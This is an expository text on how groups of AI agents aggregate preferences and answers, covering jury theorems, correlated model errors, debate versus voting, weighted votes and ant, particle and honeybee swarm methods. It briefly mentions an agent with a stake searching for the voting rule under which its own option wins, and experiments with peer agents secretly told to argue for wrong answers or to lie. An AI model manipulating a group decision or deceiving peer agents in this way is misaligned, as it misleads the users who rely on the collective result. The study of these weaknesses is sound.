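In *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, Du (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus two users' ratings of five options. In the main cases, the option with the highest total rating differed from the one with the highest minimum rating. In one case, the first user gave option C a 1 and option D a 4, and the second gave C a 9 and D a 4. C has the higher total, 10 against 8, but D has the higher minimum, 4 against 1.

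When the prompt didn't mention who should choose between such criteria, the models picked an option in 93–98% of cases. They always picked one when the users delegated the choice. When the users kept the choice, the models almost never picked an option and instead explained which criterion led to which option and asked the users to decide.

When the models had delegated authority and the ratings were randomly generated, GPT chose the option with the highest total in 79% of its answers, Qwen in 81% and Claude in 53%. In the case above, GPT and Qwen chose C and Claude chose D. The models weren't making arithmetic mistakes, since all three applied both criteria perfectly when told which to use. None of them had a settled policy either. In a separate test, repeating an identical prompt changed the chosen option in 8% of cases for GPT, 10% for Qwen and 20% for Claude.

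These models had no stake in the result, but an agent with one can look for the rule under which its own option wins. Users can make this harder by fixing the rule, the tie-break and the list of voters before any agent has access to the others' rankings.

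## Voting to find the right answer

The agents in the migration example prefer different languages, and no language is the correct one. Agents can also disagree about facts, such as whether the Rust version will run faster than the Go version. On such questions, we can judge a voting rule by how often it produces the right answer. Arrow's theorem is about conflicting preferences and doesn't limit this accuracy.

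Disagreements about preferences and about facts can mix, since an agent that wants to use Rust has a reason to vote that Rust is faster. Research on factual voting mostly assumes that every agent is trying to answer correctly.

### The Condorcet jury theorem

Condorcet published the basic result in 1785. Suppose an odd number *n* of voters choose between two answers. Each is right with probability *p*, and their errors are independent. If *p* is above 1/2, the majority is right more often as the group grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%. The probability of a correct majority is

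*P*(*n*) = Σ<sub>*k*=(*n*+1)/2</sub><sup>*n*</sup> [*n*! / (*k*! (*n* − *k*)!)] *p<sup>k</sup>* (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−*k*</sup>.

With five voters who are each right 60% of the time, exactly three are right with probability 34.6%, four with probability 25.9% and all five with probability 7.8%. The majority is therefore right 68.3% of the time.

Adding two voters to a group of three raises the majority's accuracy from 64.8% to 68.3% if each voter is independently right 60% of the time. The new voters can change the result only if the first three split two to one. The original majority is right by one vote 43.2% of the time, and the new voters overturn it if both are wrong, which has a probability of 16%. It is wrong by one vote 28.8% of the time, and the new voters correct it if both are right, which has a probability of 36%. The new voters therefore turn a right result into a wrong one in 6.9%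 of all votes and a wrong result into a right one in 10.4%.

If each voter is right less than half the time, the same reasoning runs in reverse and larger groups do worse.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, give a simple lower bound on the majority's accuracy, 1 − exp(−2*n*(*p* − 1/2)²), where *n* is the number of voters and *p* is the probability that each is right. The bound guarantees 99% accuracy with 231 voters if each is right 60% of the time, but if each is right 51% of the time, it takes about 23,000 voters to guarantee the same accuracy.

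With more than two answers, a plurality vote can find the correct one even if each voter is right less than half the time. If each voter picks the correct answer with probability 40% and two wrong ones with probability 30% each, a large independent group will almost always choose correctly. But if a wrong answer is the most likely pick, a larger group will choose it more reliably.

### What shared errors do

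Suppose that half the time all the voters copy a single draw, which is right 60% of the time, and otherwise they vote independently. The majority's accuracy is then 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × *P*(*n*). Since *P*(*n*) is at most 1, accuracy can't exceed 80%, however many voters there are.

| Voters | Independent, each right 60% | Independent, each right 40% | Each right 60%, copying half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
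| 1 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% | 64% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% | 72% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 79% |

Copies of one language model often make identical choices, so they resemble the voters in the last column. Models from different companies also share many errors, so using a mix of them is not a complete remedy.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared pairs of models on questions that both got wrong, because two good models naturally agree on correct answers. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas picking wrong answers at random would have produced 33% agreement. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different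 companies.

Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the others, but it is just as harmful to a vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but on average the failing models picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

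Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one implies the other. If the errors of *k* voters have an average pairwise correlation of φ, they are worth

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent votes. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 votes, and adding more models like them could never raise this above 1/0.391, or 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time. Its best member managed 71.8%, and independent voters with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

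Kohli counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority of 100 human annotators, and people disagreed about many of the sentence pairs. Some shared "errors" may therefore be consistent differences in how models and people read ambiguous sentences. The panel was also worth only about two votes in a different task, where the models chose the better of two responses.

### How often all the models fail together

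A group with fewer effective votes can be right more often than a group with more. The copying voters have a correlation of 0.5, so 25 of them have only 1.9 effective votes, but their majority is right 72% of the time, more often than the majority of five independent voters.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that pairwise correlations between models' errors don't determine how often every model fails on the same question. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time. If the number of wrong models is always zero or two, with every such combination equally likely, the three never all fail together. If it is always one or three, again with every combination equally likely, they all fail together a quarter of the time. In both cases, any two models' errors are uncorrelated.

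A vote can't pick an answer that no model gave, so its accuracy can't exceed 1 − β, where β is the rate at which all models fail together. In a large group of copying voters, β is about 20%, which gives the 80% limit. The same limit applies to a router, a program that chooses which model should answer each question.

Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. There were 17 problems that no model solved, so β was 5.2%, more than twice the 2.3% predicted from the pairwise correlations. β was 7.9% on programming tasks and 12.7% on graduate-level science questions without multiple-choice options. These estimates are rough because there were so few joint failures, and β for the mathematics problems could plausibly be between 3% and 8%.

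These limits leave room for improvement, but they are hard to reach. In a smaller pool of 15 models, the best model scored 92.3% on a mix of benchmarks, while a perfect router would have scored 96.7%. None of the four real routers that Chen tried gained much over the best single model. One of them, a language model given a summary of every model's strengths, chose the same model for every question.

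### Debate against a simple vote

Agents might do better if they discuss a question before they vote. In multi-agent debate, each agent answers, reads the others' answers and revises its own, usually for a few rounds. Choi and colleagues tested how much of the benefit comes from the discussion and how much from having several answers to vote on. Five copies of a small model answered questions from seven benchmarks covering arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, common sense and human preferences between responses.

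| Model | Single agent | Best debate | Majority vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.72 |

The "best debate" is the best of nine versions, which differed in the number of rounds and in who saw whose answers. For Qwen, the vote's lead comes entirely from the two mathematical benchmarks. On the other five, the best debate averaged 0.70 and the vote 0.69. For Llama, the vote still led on those five, 0.66 to 0.65.

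Some earlier reports that debate beats voting may reflect how researchers extracted the final answers from the models' text. With an older extraction method, debate scored 75% on school mathematics and voting scored 67%. When the agents had to give their final answers in a fixed format, voting scored 94% and debate 89%.

### The martingale argument

Choi and colleagues explain the result with a model in which debate leaves each agent's expected accuracy unchanged. A quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value is called a martingale. Each agent's belief works like an urn of balls, with one colour for each answer:

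1. Five identical agents each start with six balls for the correct answer and four for a wrong one. An agent answers by drawing a ball at random and putting it back, so it is right with probability 60%.
2. Every agent sees all five answers, including its own, and adds a matching ball to its urn for each.
3. On average, three of the five answers are correct. The urn then holds nine correct balls out of 15, which is still 60%.
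4. In a particular debate, luck can move the beliefs either way. Five correct answers raise the share to 11/15, or 73%, and five wrong ones lower it to 6/15, or 40%. Averaged over all possible draws, the share stays at 60%, and the same holds in every later round.

In general, suppose an urn has *S* balls, a share *p* of which are correct, and the agent sees *m* answers whose average probability of being correct is *p*. The expected new share of correct balls is (*pS* + *pm*)/(*S* + *m*) = *p*.

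Debate makes the agents less independent, because they all add the same balls. In this example, each agent is right 60% of the time both before and after one round of debate, but the accuracy of the vote falls from 68.3% to 67.5%.

The proof assumes that each agent is as likely to be right as the average agent whose answer it sees. This holds if identical agents all see one another's answers, but it can fail if each agent sees only some of the others' answers.

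A more questionable assumption of the urn model is that an agent adds one ball for every answer, however good or bad the argument for it. People who favour debate expect correct arguments to be more convincing, which would raise the share of correct balls, but the proof can't show whether they're right.

In the experiments, the agents' average accuracy mostly stayed flat from round to round, as the model predicts. Exceptions included Qwen's fall from 49% to 40% on formal logic over five rounds. Qwen agents answered 81% of arithmetic questions correctly when working alone but only 54% in the first recorded round of debate, so seeing other agents' answers may have reduced accuracy mostly at the start.

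Debate helps if something biases the agents' updates towards the correct answer. When Choi and colleagues made agents keep any correct answer they gave, Qwen's average accuracy rose to 82–84%, but this requires knowing the correct answers. A practical substitute is to have agents either keep an answer that matched the last majority or adopt the majority's answer with probability 30%. These changes raised the accuracy of a two-round debate from 73% to 76%, just below the 77% of a plain vote.

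### Tests on stronger models

The main experiments used models with only seven or eight billion parameters. Choi and colleagues also ran shorter tests on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and on GPT-4. In those tests, the best debate came within about one percentage point of the vote on every benchmark.

Debate looks better in a later study. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, combined Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B on difficult questions with ten options each. These are unweighted averages over eight subjects:

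| Method | Answers generated per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Vote without debate | 3 | 79.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 revising its own answer | 4 | 82.7% |
| Debate followed by a vote | 12 | 83.7% |

Debate beat the initial vote in all eight subjects, with the largest gain in engineering, from 67.6% to 80.0%. But a single model that checked its own work achieved most of the average gain with a third of the compute. A vote among 12 independent answers would have been a fairer baseline for debate.

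Researchers have made that comparison with smaller models. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compared a three-round debate among three agents with a vote among nine independent answers. Debate beat a single answer on most tasks, but it never beat the vote, which scored 2.3 points higher on common-sense questions. Debate also used 3.4 times as many tokens, because agents reread one another's answers. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), agents that revised their answers alone scored 66.7% on hard questions, while agents that debated scored 60.7%.

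Debate's average effect can hide large effects on individual questions. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports that debate helped on many questions and hurt on many others, so the gains and losses mostly cancelled out. Using different models appears to improve the balance. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, teams of different models overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical models.

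Debate can also make a wrong answer look certain. When the three models tested by Wang and colleagues first disagreed on a question, they ended up unanimously agreeing on a wrong answer 23.9% of the time. The rate was 12% in mathematics and 35% in law. Agreement between models from different companies does not guarantee a right answer either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared four GPT and Claude models on 46 science questions, and all four were wrong on six. The sample is small, but the models were often confident in the wrong answers they shared.

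### Consensus or voting

Instead of voting, agents can discuss a question until enough of them accept one answer. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared four voting rules with three levels of required agreement, from a simple majority to unanimity. Three agents running on the small model Llama 3 8B discussed each question.

| Benchmark | Type | Voting | Consensus |
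|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | knowledge | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | knowledge | 31.1 | 36.0 |
| GPQA | knowledge | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | reasoning | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| StrategyQA | reasoning | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| MuSR | reasoning | 54.8 | 28.4 |

Kaesberg and colleagues recommend consensus for knowledge questions, where it was 2.8 points better on average, and voting for reasoning, where it was 13.2 points better. Voting's 13.2-point advantage comes almost entirely from two benchmarks, a reading test and a set of murder mysteries. On StrategyQA, which also tests reasoning, the two methods were practically equal.

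Agents that voted also had to talk for three rounds first, while agents that sought consensus stopped after 1.4 rounds on average. But in a separate test, longer discussion before a vote slightly reduced accuracy, so the extra discussion may not explain voting's advantage.

Approval voting failed to produce a decision in 59% of cases because the agents tended to approve every answer. Having each agent draft an answer before seeing the other agents' answers raised accuracy by up to 3.3%, which fits the jury theorem's assumption that votes are independent.

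### Weighted votes

If some agents are more accurate than others, their votes should count for more. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, derive the best weights for agents with independent errors. On questions with *K* options, an agent that is right with probability *x* should have a weight of

*w* = ln[(*K* − 1)*x* / (1 − *x*)].

With two options, this weight is the logarithm of the agent's odds of being right. Independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds, so the logarithms add. An agent that is right 90% of the time has a weight of ln 9 = 2.20, and one that is right 60% of the time has a weight of ln 1.5 = 0.41. The better agent outweighs five of the weaker ones but not six. If all agents are equally accurate, the rule reduces to a simple majority vote.

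Setting the weights requires knowing how accurate each agent is, which is normally measured on questions with known answers. Ai and colleagues instead estimate accuracy from how often the models agree with one another over many questions. This method can overestimate the accuracy of models that make the same mistakes, because their agreement counts as evidence that they are accurate.

Agents can also report a probability for each answer instead of casting a single vote. Wang and colleagues combine these reports in a linear opinion pool,

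*P*(*y*) = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *w<sub>i</sub>* π<sub>*i*</sub>(*y*),

where π<sub>*i*</sub>(*y*) is the probability that agent *i* gives to answer *y*, and the weights sum to one. They give all agents equal weight and use the pool to decide when to ask a person. On questions with known answers, they find a threshold that the correct answer's pooled probability exceeds 95% of the time. For a new question, the system keeps every answer above the threshold and acts alone only if exactly one remains.

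After the last round of debate, this rule flagged 82% of the unanimous wrong answers and 32% of the unanimous correct ones for human review. A simpler rule, which flagged an answer whenever the top pooled probability was below 0.95, worked about as well, flagging 79% of the wrong answers and 27% of the correct ones.

### Using each agent's prediction of the others

In 2017, Prelec and colleagues proposed asking voters for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. Their rule selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than the voters predicted. Suppose 60% of a group choose answer X and 40% choose Y, but on average they predicted that 75% would choose X. Y wins because it got 40% instead of the predicted 25%. The rule can select the correct answer even when only a minority chooses it, if that minority knows a fact that most people don't and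 therefore expects to be outvoted.

Ai and colleagues adapt the rule to language models by calculating the predictions from the models' past answers. If *N* agents give the answers *a*<sub>1</sub>, …, *a<sub>N</sub>*, the score of answer *s* is

(votes for *s*) − Σ<sub>*i*</sub> [1/(*N* − 1)] Σ<sub>*j*≠*i*</sub> Pr(*A<sub>i</sub>* = *s* | *A<sub>j</sub>* = *a<sub>j</sub>*).

The subtracted term is the number of votes for *s* that the agents would expect based on one another's answers. In an example with two options, two of four agents are always right and the other two guess. When both guessers are wrong, the vote is tied at 2–2. The reliable agents always agree, so each one's vote predicts the other's, which raises the expected count for the correct answer to 2.33. It gets only 2 votes, so the rule selects the wrong answer.

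Ai and colleagues therefore propose an inverse rule, which calculates the expected votes as if each agent had given a different answer from its actual one. In the tied case, the correct answer then gets 2 votes against an expected 1.67, so it wins. The inverse rule is always right in this example, while a majority vote with random tie-breaking is right 7/8 of the time and the original rule 3/4 of the time.

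These are the results with four fairly strong models, including GPT-4o:

| Task | Majority | Inverse rule | Estimated weights | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response | 72.2% | 73.3% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| General knowledge | 89.3% | 90.0% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| Dropout from a health programme | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

The gains over a majority vote are about 0.5 to 1.5 points, but they reached 14 points in some teams that included weak models, where equal votes do more harm. On general knowledge the best single model still won, although identifying it requires an answer key. The other weighting methods Kohli tested on the nine judges closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voters, even with access to the correct labels.

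### Facts that only one agent knows

In most of these experiments, every agent saw the same question and had the same information. Discussion matters more when agents have different information. Suppose four agents are choosing between two houses. All of them know the same three advantages of the first house, and each knows a different advantage of the second. Without discussion, all four would vote for the first house, although the second has four advantages in total and is the better choice.

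Psychologists call a problem a hidden profile when the facts that identify the best option are split among the members of a group. Anthropic tested groups of four agents on such problems, including hiring and investment decisions, with 400 episodes per model. The agents discussed two options and then voted. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time, while groups running on other Claude models chose it only 17–36% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected by chance. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so the groups failed because they didn't share the facts or didn't act on them. Human groups have the same problem, as they tend to keep discussing what everyone already knows.

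Trusting every unusual report would not solve the problem, because some reports may be false. In another Anthropic experiment, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts. One scout sometimes lied, and the agent could discover this only by noticing contradictions between the reports. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Making an agent more sceptical of claims that only one source reports will help it deal with the lying scout but hurt its performance on the hidden profile.

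### Conformity to peers

Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, studied an agent that makes the final decision after reading five peers' opinions. The researchers secretly instructed some peers to argue for a particular wrong answer. Most models withstood one or two such peers, but their accuracy fell sharply with three. With five, Gemma3 12B was right less than 10% of the time. A reasoning model was similarly vulnerable.

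The collapse at three dishonest peers isn't necessarily irrational. If the deciding agent and the two honest peers all favour the correct answer, three dishonest peers make it a 3–3 tie, and a fourth puts the agent in the minority. An agent that believed its peers were honest, independent and as capable as itself would be right to follow a clear majority. But the dishonest peers here all had the same instructions, so their agreement was no evidence that they were right.

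The length of an argument also affected decisions, which is harder to justify. When one dishonest peer expanded its case from one sentence to several paragraphs, the deciding agent's accuracy fell, even though the answer the peer argued for was just as wrong. More capable peers were also more persuasive. Ko and colleagues tested older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, so these effects may be larger or smaller in current models.

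## Ant, bee and particle swarm methods

Unlike voting, swarm methods need no list of options and no one to count ballots, because the group's decision builds up from many small local actions.

### Stigmergy

The French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the word "stigmergy" in 1959, from the Greek for "sting" and "work", to explain how termites rebuild a nest without a plan or a leader. In *A Brief History of Stigmergy*, Theraulaz and Bonabeau retell his account of how pillars form. Workers first drop pellets of soil at random. The pellets carry a pheromone that attracts other workers, so a pile that happens to reach a critical size draws more pellets and becomes more attractive. If there are too few builders, the pheromone fades before the next worker passes and no pillar forms. Adding workers can therefore take a colony from no pillars to many, instead of just speeding up the work.

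Unfinished work can act as the mark that guides the next step. One solitary wasp builds a mud funnel over its nest in five stages, and the shape after each stage prompts the next. When a researcher made a hole in a funnel after the third stage, the wasp built a second funnel on top of the first, because the hole resembled the one that normally prompts it to start building. An agent that reacts only to what it finds can continue another's work at any stage, but it may also repeat work without noticing.

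Later experiments cast doubt on the role of the pheromone. Facchini, Rathery and colleagues (2024), in *Substrate evaporation drives collective construction in termites*, gave termites unscented pellets on a damp clay disk with small pillars or a thin wall. The termites picked up pellets wherever they happened to be, but dropped them mostly on sharply curved surfaces and at the edge of the disk, where water evaporates fastest. In 7 of 11 experiments with a wall, they dropped pellets mainly at the two ends of its top edge, although the edge was the same height along its whole length. If evaporation is the cue, the termites are still using stigmergy, because each pellet changes the surface that the next worker meets.

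### Ant colony optimisation

Some ants lay a pheromone trail between food and nest, and others tend to follow the stronger trail. Ant colony optimisation, which Marco Dorigo and colleagues developed in the early 1990s, uses simulated trails to search for short routes. Dorigo, Birattari and Stützle (2006), in *Ant Colony Optimization*, explain the original version with the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of a set of cities. An ant in city *i* moves to an unvisited city *j* with probability

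*p<sub>ij</sub>* = τ<sub>*ij*</sub><sup>α</sup> η<sub>*ij*</sub><sup>β</sup> / Σ<sub>*l*</sub> τ<sub>*il*</sub><sup>α</sup> η<sub>*il*</sub><sup>β</sup>,

where τ<sub>*ij*</sub> is the trail on the link, η<sub>*ij*</sub> is 1 divided by its length, and the sum covers all the cities the ant could visit next. The exponents α and β set how much the trail and the length count. Once every ant has finished its tour, the trails change:

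τ<sub>*ij*</sub> ← (1 − ρ) τ<sub>*ij*</sub> + Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *Q*/*L<sub>k</sub>*.

A fraction ρ of the old trail evaporates, and each ant *k* that used the link adds a constant *Q* divided by the length *L<sub>k</sub>* of its whole tour. Links in short tours gain more trail, and evaporation gradually removes the rest.

Suppose ten ants choose between two paths of lengths 1 and 2. Half the trail evaporates each round, both trails start at 1, *Q* is 1, and the ants go by the trail alone (α = 1, β = 0). If the ants always split exactly in line with the probabilities, the first rounds look like this:

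| Round | Ants on short path | Ants on long path | Short trail afterwards | Long trail afterwards | Next share on short path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5.5 | 3.0 | 65% |
| 2 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 74% |
| 3 | 7.4 | 2.6 | 12.0 | 2.9 | 80% |
| 4 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 14.0 | 2.5 | 85% |

In round 1, for instance, both trails drop to 0.5, then the short trail gains 5 × 1 and the long trail gains 5 × 1/2, without any ant comparing the two paths.

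### How early luck locks in the worse path

Real ants react to trails more strongly than in this example. In laboratory experiments, researchers connected an ant nest to food by two bridges. If *m*<sub>1</sub> ants have used the first bridge and *m*<sub>2</sub> the second, the next ant takes the first with a probability of about

(*m*<sub>1</sub> + 20)² / [(*m*<sub>1</sub> + 20)² + (*m*<sub>2</sub> + 20)²].

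If the first ten ants all happen to use the same bridge, the next ant also uses it with probability 69%. After 100 such ants, the probability is 97%. When the bridges were equally long, almost the whole colony ended up on one of them, and over many repetitions each bridge was the favored one about half the time.

An exponent of 2 also speeds up the two-path example. The share on the short path rises from 50% to 77% and then 94%, instead of 65% and 74%. But suppose nine of the first ten ants pick the long path by chance. These are the expected shares on the short path in the following rounds:

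| Exponent α | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 8% | 5% | 2% |

The colony recovers with an exponent of 1, but with an exponent of 2 the long path's lead grows even though each ant on it leaves half as much trail. At least nine of ten ants start on the long path in about 1% of runs, so most runs settle on the short path, but a colony that has locked in to the long one is unlikely to switch.

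One remedy is a minimum trail level. If all ten ants keep using the long path, its trail settles at 10. With a minimum of 0.5 on the short path and an exponent of 1, each ant still has a 4.8% chance of trying the short path, and at least one of the ten does so in 39% of rounds. The MAX-MIN Ant System, one of the two most successful variants according to Dorigo and colleagues, combines such limits with a rule that only the best ant adds to the trail. The other, Ant Colony System, has each ant weaken the trail on the links it has just used, so that later ants in the same round try other links. This addresses the problem of identical agents all making the same choice.

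Researchers have proved that both variants converge to an optimal solution, but the proofs don't show how long this takes. *Convergence and Running Time of Time-dependent Ant Colony Algorithms* (2025) bounds the time for a version in which evaporation slows down. The evaporation rate in round *m* must be below 1/(2*Lm*), where *L* is the number of steps in a route. For a 20-step route, the rate must be below 2.5% in the first round and below 0.025% in the hundredth. The bound on the number of rounds grows exponentially with *L*, so it is of little use for long routes.

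Living colonies also get stuck, and *Key Factors for the Emergence of Collective Decision in Invertebrates* reviews experiments in which ants kept visiting a poor food source after a better one appeared. Trails that fade quickly suit temporary food sources, while lasting trails suit permanent ones. Grüter, Schürch and colleagues (2012) found in *Negative Feedback Enables Fast and Flexible Collective Decision-Making in Ants* that crowding at a feeder pushed ants towards the alternatives, which kept the colony flexible despite strong trails.

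### Particle swarms and flocks

In 1987 the computer scientist Craig Reynolds animated a flock of simulated birds with three rules. Each bird steers away from neighbours that are too close, matches the average direction and speed of those nearby, and moves towards their average position. The flock turns and splits around obstacles without a leader.

James Kennedy and Russell Eberhart drew on such simulations for particle swarm optimisation, which they introduced in 1995. It searches for the lowest (or highest) value of a function by moving many points, called particles, through the space of possible solutions. Lehre and Witt (2011), in *Finite First Hitting Time versus Stochastic Convergence in Particle Swarm Optimisation*, give the standard rule for a particle's velocity *V* and position *X*:

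*V* ← ω*V* + φ₁*R*(*P* − *X*) + φ₂*S*(*G* − *X*), then *X* ← *X* + *V*.

The first term is inertia, which keeps the particle moving the way it was going. The second pulls it towards *P*, the best position it has visited, and the third towards *G*, the best position any particle has visited. *R* and *S* are random numbers between 0 and 1, redrawn each time, and ω, φ₁ and φ₂ set the strength of each term.

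Suppose the swarm is looking for the minimum of *x*², which is at 0. A particle has just moved from 8, its best position so far, to 10, so its velocity is 2. The swarm's best position is 3. With ω = 0.5, φ₁ = φ₂ = 1 and both random numbers at 0.5, the new velocity is 1 − 1 − 3.5 = −3.5, and the particle moves to 6.5.

Early convergence results replaced the random numbers with constants and assumed that *P* and *G* no longer change. Under those assumptions, a particle converges if |ω| < 1 and φ₁ + φ₂ lies between 0 and 4(1 + ω). The point it converges to is a weighted average of *P* and *G*, which need not be near a minimum.

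Lehre and Witt prove that the basic method can stall even on very simple functions. For example, a single particle starts at 10 with velocity −1 and ω = 0.5. Every step towards 0 brings it to a new best position, so *P*, *G* and *X* coincide and both pulls vanish. Only inertia then moves the particle, and its velocity halves at each step. It moves 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125, and never gets past 9. Two particles that start at 184 and 185 and move slowly towards 0 can also stall, and for some settings the expected time to reach 0 is infinite. Adding a little noise to the velocity makes the expected time finite, at least in one dimension.

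*Explanation of Stagnation at Points that are not Local Optima* (2015) identifies broader conditions under which a swarm almost surely stops at a point that isn't a local optimum. By contrast, *On the Global Convergence of Particle Swarm Optimization Methods* (2022) proves convergence to the global minimum. The results are compatible because the later proof treats the swarm as a continuous cloud of very many particles, which is much less likely than one or two particles to run out of momentum in the same place. Neither paper gives a firm guarantee for a swarm of 30 particles, so it is sensible to restart such a search several times.

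### Algorithms named after animals

Researchers have since published search methods named after wolves, bats, fireflies, whales and many other animals. The operations researcher Kenneth Sörensen argued in 2015 that these metaphors often present old ideas in new vocabulary and make it hard to see what, if anything, has changed. Critics have also checked the formulas of several methods. Dennis Weyland showed in 2010 that harmony search, which takes its terms from jazz improvisation, is a special case of an evolutionary method from the 1970s. Christian Camacho-Villalón, Dorigo and Thomas Stützle concluded in 2020 that the grey wolf, firefly and bat algorithms consist of ideas already known from particle swarms and similar methods.

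The criticism applies less to ant colony optimisation, whose trail update was new when it appeared. But the trail update accounts for only part of the method's performance. Dorigo and colleagues report that the best-performing versions rely heavily on local search, an ordinary technique that improves each ant's route by small changes. A fair test of any such method would compare it with the same local search started from random points.

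### How honeybees choose a nest site

When a honeybee colony splits, a swarm of around 10,000 bees gathers on a branch while 200 to 500 scouts look for a new home. Soma, Bouteiller and colleagues (2024), in *The Hive Mind is a Single Reinforcement Learning Agent*, summarise the process:

1. A scout inspects a site, returns and performs a waggle dance that indicates where it is. The better the site seems, the longer the dance.
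2. Other scouts follow a dance they come across, inspect that site themselves and dance for it in turn.
3. Scouts also give stop signals, which make other bees break off their dances.
4. When enough scouts support one site, they have a quorum, and the whole swarm leaves for it.

Suppose half the scouts visit a site of quality 0.8 and the other half visit a site of quality 0.4. The scouts from the better site dance twice as long, so they attract twice as many recruits. If every scout then follows the first dance it meets, the ratio between the groups doubles each round, and the better site's share rises from 50% to 67%, then 80%, then 89%.

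Stop signals, which scouts use to silence dancers for a rival site, can decide between two equally good sites, which recruitment alone doesn't do. If 55 scouts support one site and 45 the other, and each group silences one rival dancer for every ten of its own members, the groups shrink to 50.5 and 39.5. The larger group's share grows from 55% to 56%, and the gap widens with each round.

### Speed, accuracy and the comparison with a vote

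A low quorum speeds up decisions but makes mistakes more likely. In a simplified swarm, scouts report one at a time, and each independently supports the better of two sites with probability 60%. The swarm leaves as soon as the number of supporters for either site reaches the quorum.

| Quorum | Right choice | Average number of reports | Majority vote with the same accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1 | 1 voter |
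| 3 | 68% | 4.1 | 5 voters |
| 13 | 85% | 21 | 25 voters |
| 51 | 98% | 85 | 101 voters |

The accuracies match those from the Condorcet jury theorem because the first site to get three supporters is also the one that would win a majority of five. The quorum just saves the swarm from waiting for reports that can't change the result. Raising the quorum from 13 to 51 cuts the error rate from 15% to 2% but takes four times as many reports, so a swarm exposed to rain may reasonably use a smaller quorum.

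Real scouts aren't independent, since they learn about sites from one another's dances. *Independence and interdependence in the nest-site choice by honeybee swarms* (2009) analyses a model by Christian List, Christian Elsholtz and Thomas Seeley in which dances affect which site a bee visits, but the bee can still judge the site's quality for itself and bases the length of its own dance on that judgement. Following dances spreads information about sites quickly, but mistakes would spread too if bees also copied one another's judgements of quality.

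A bee swarm also differs from voting rules designed for agents that want different things. No scout ranks all the sites, and many see only one. A dance conveys how good a site is as well as the bee's preference for it, so strength of support counts for more than it does under plurality voting. Agents with conflicting goals could easily manipulate such a rule. For example, if the supporters of the 0.4 site danced as though its quality were 1, their site would win.

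### A swarm as a single learner

Soma and colleagues prove that this kind of recruitment is equivalent to a version of the replicator equation. If a share π<sub>*a*</sub> of the scouts supports site *a*, whose quality is *q<sub>a</sub>*, and *v* is the average quality over all scouts, the share changes in one round by

π<sub>*a*</sub>(*q<sub>a</sub>* − *v*)/*v*.

In the example, *v* starts at 0.6, so the better site's share grows by 0.5 × 0.2/0.6 = 1/6, from 50% to 67%, as before.

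The second half of the result concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. Suppose a single agent picks site *a* with probability π<sub>*a*</sub>. When it tries a site and receives a reward *r*, it raises that site's probability by (*r*/*v*)(1 − π) and lowers each other site's probability by (*r*/*v*)π, where π is the current probability of the site being adjusted. The average change in its probabilities, over all the sites it might try, is exactly the change given by the formula above. The swarm therefore learns like one agent that tries many sites at once, although each scout in the model only copies the first dance it sees and no bee learns anything.

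The equivalence holds only on average. If the agent starts at 50% and happens to try the better site, the rule adds (0.8/0.6) × 0.5 = 0.67 in a single trial, which gives an impossible probability of 117%. One agent would need much smaller steps. In a swarm of *N* scouts, each scout accounts for only 1/*N* of the change, so a large swarm has the same effect as a small learning rate.

The proof assumes an infinite, well-mixed swarm. In simulations with ten sites, a swarm of 500 scouts followed the formula closely and found the best site, while much smaller swarms often settled on a worse one. Once the last supporter of a site switches, pure copying can never bring that site back. Real bees avoid this because some scouts pick a site without following a dance. The model omits this behavior, stop signals and the quorum.

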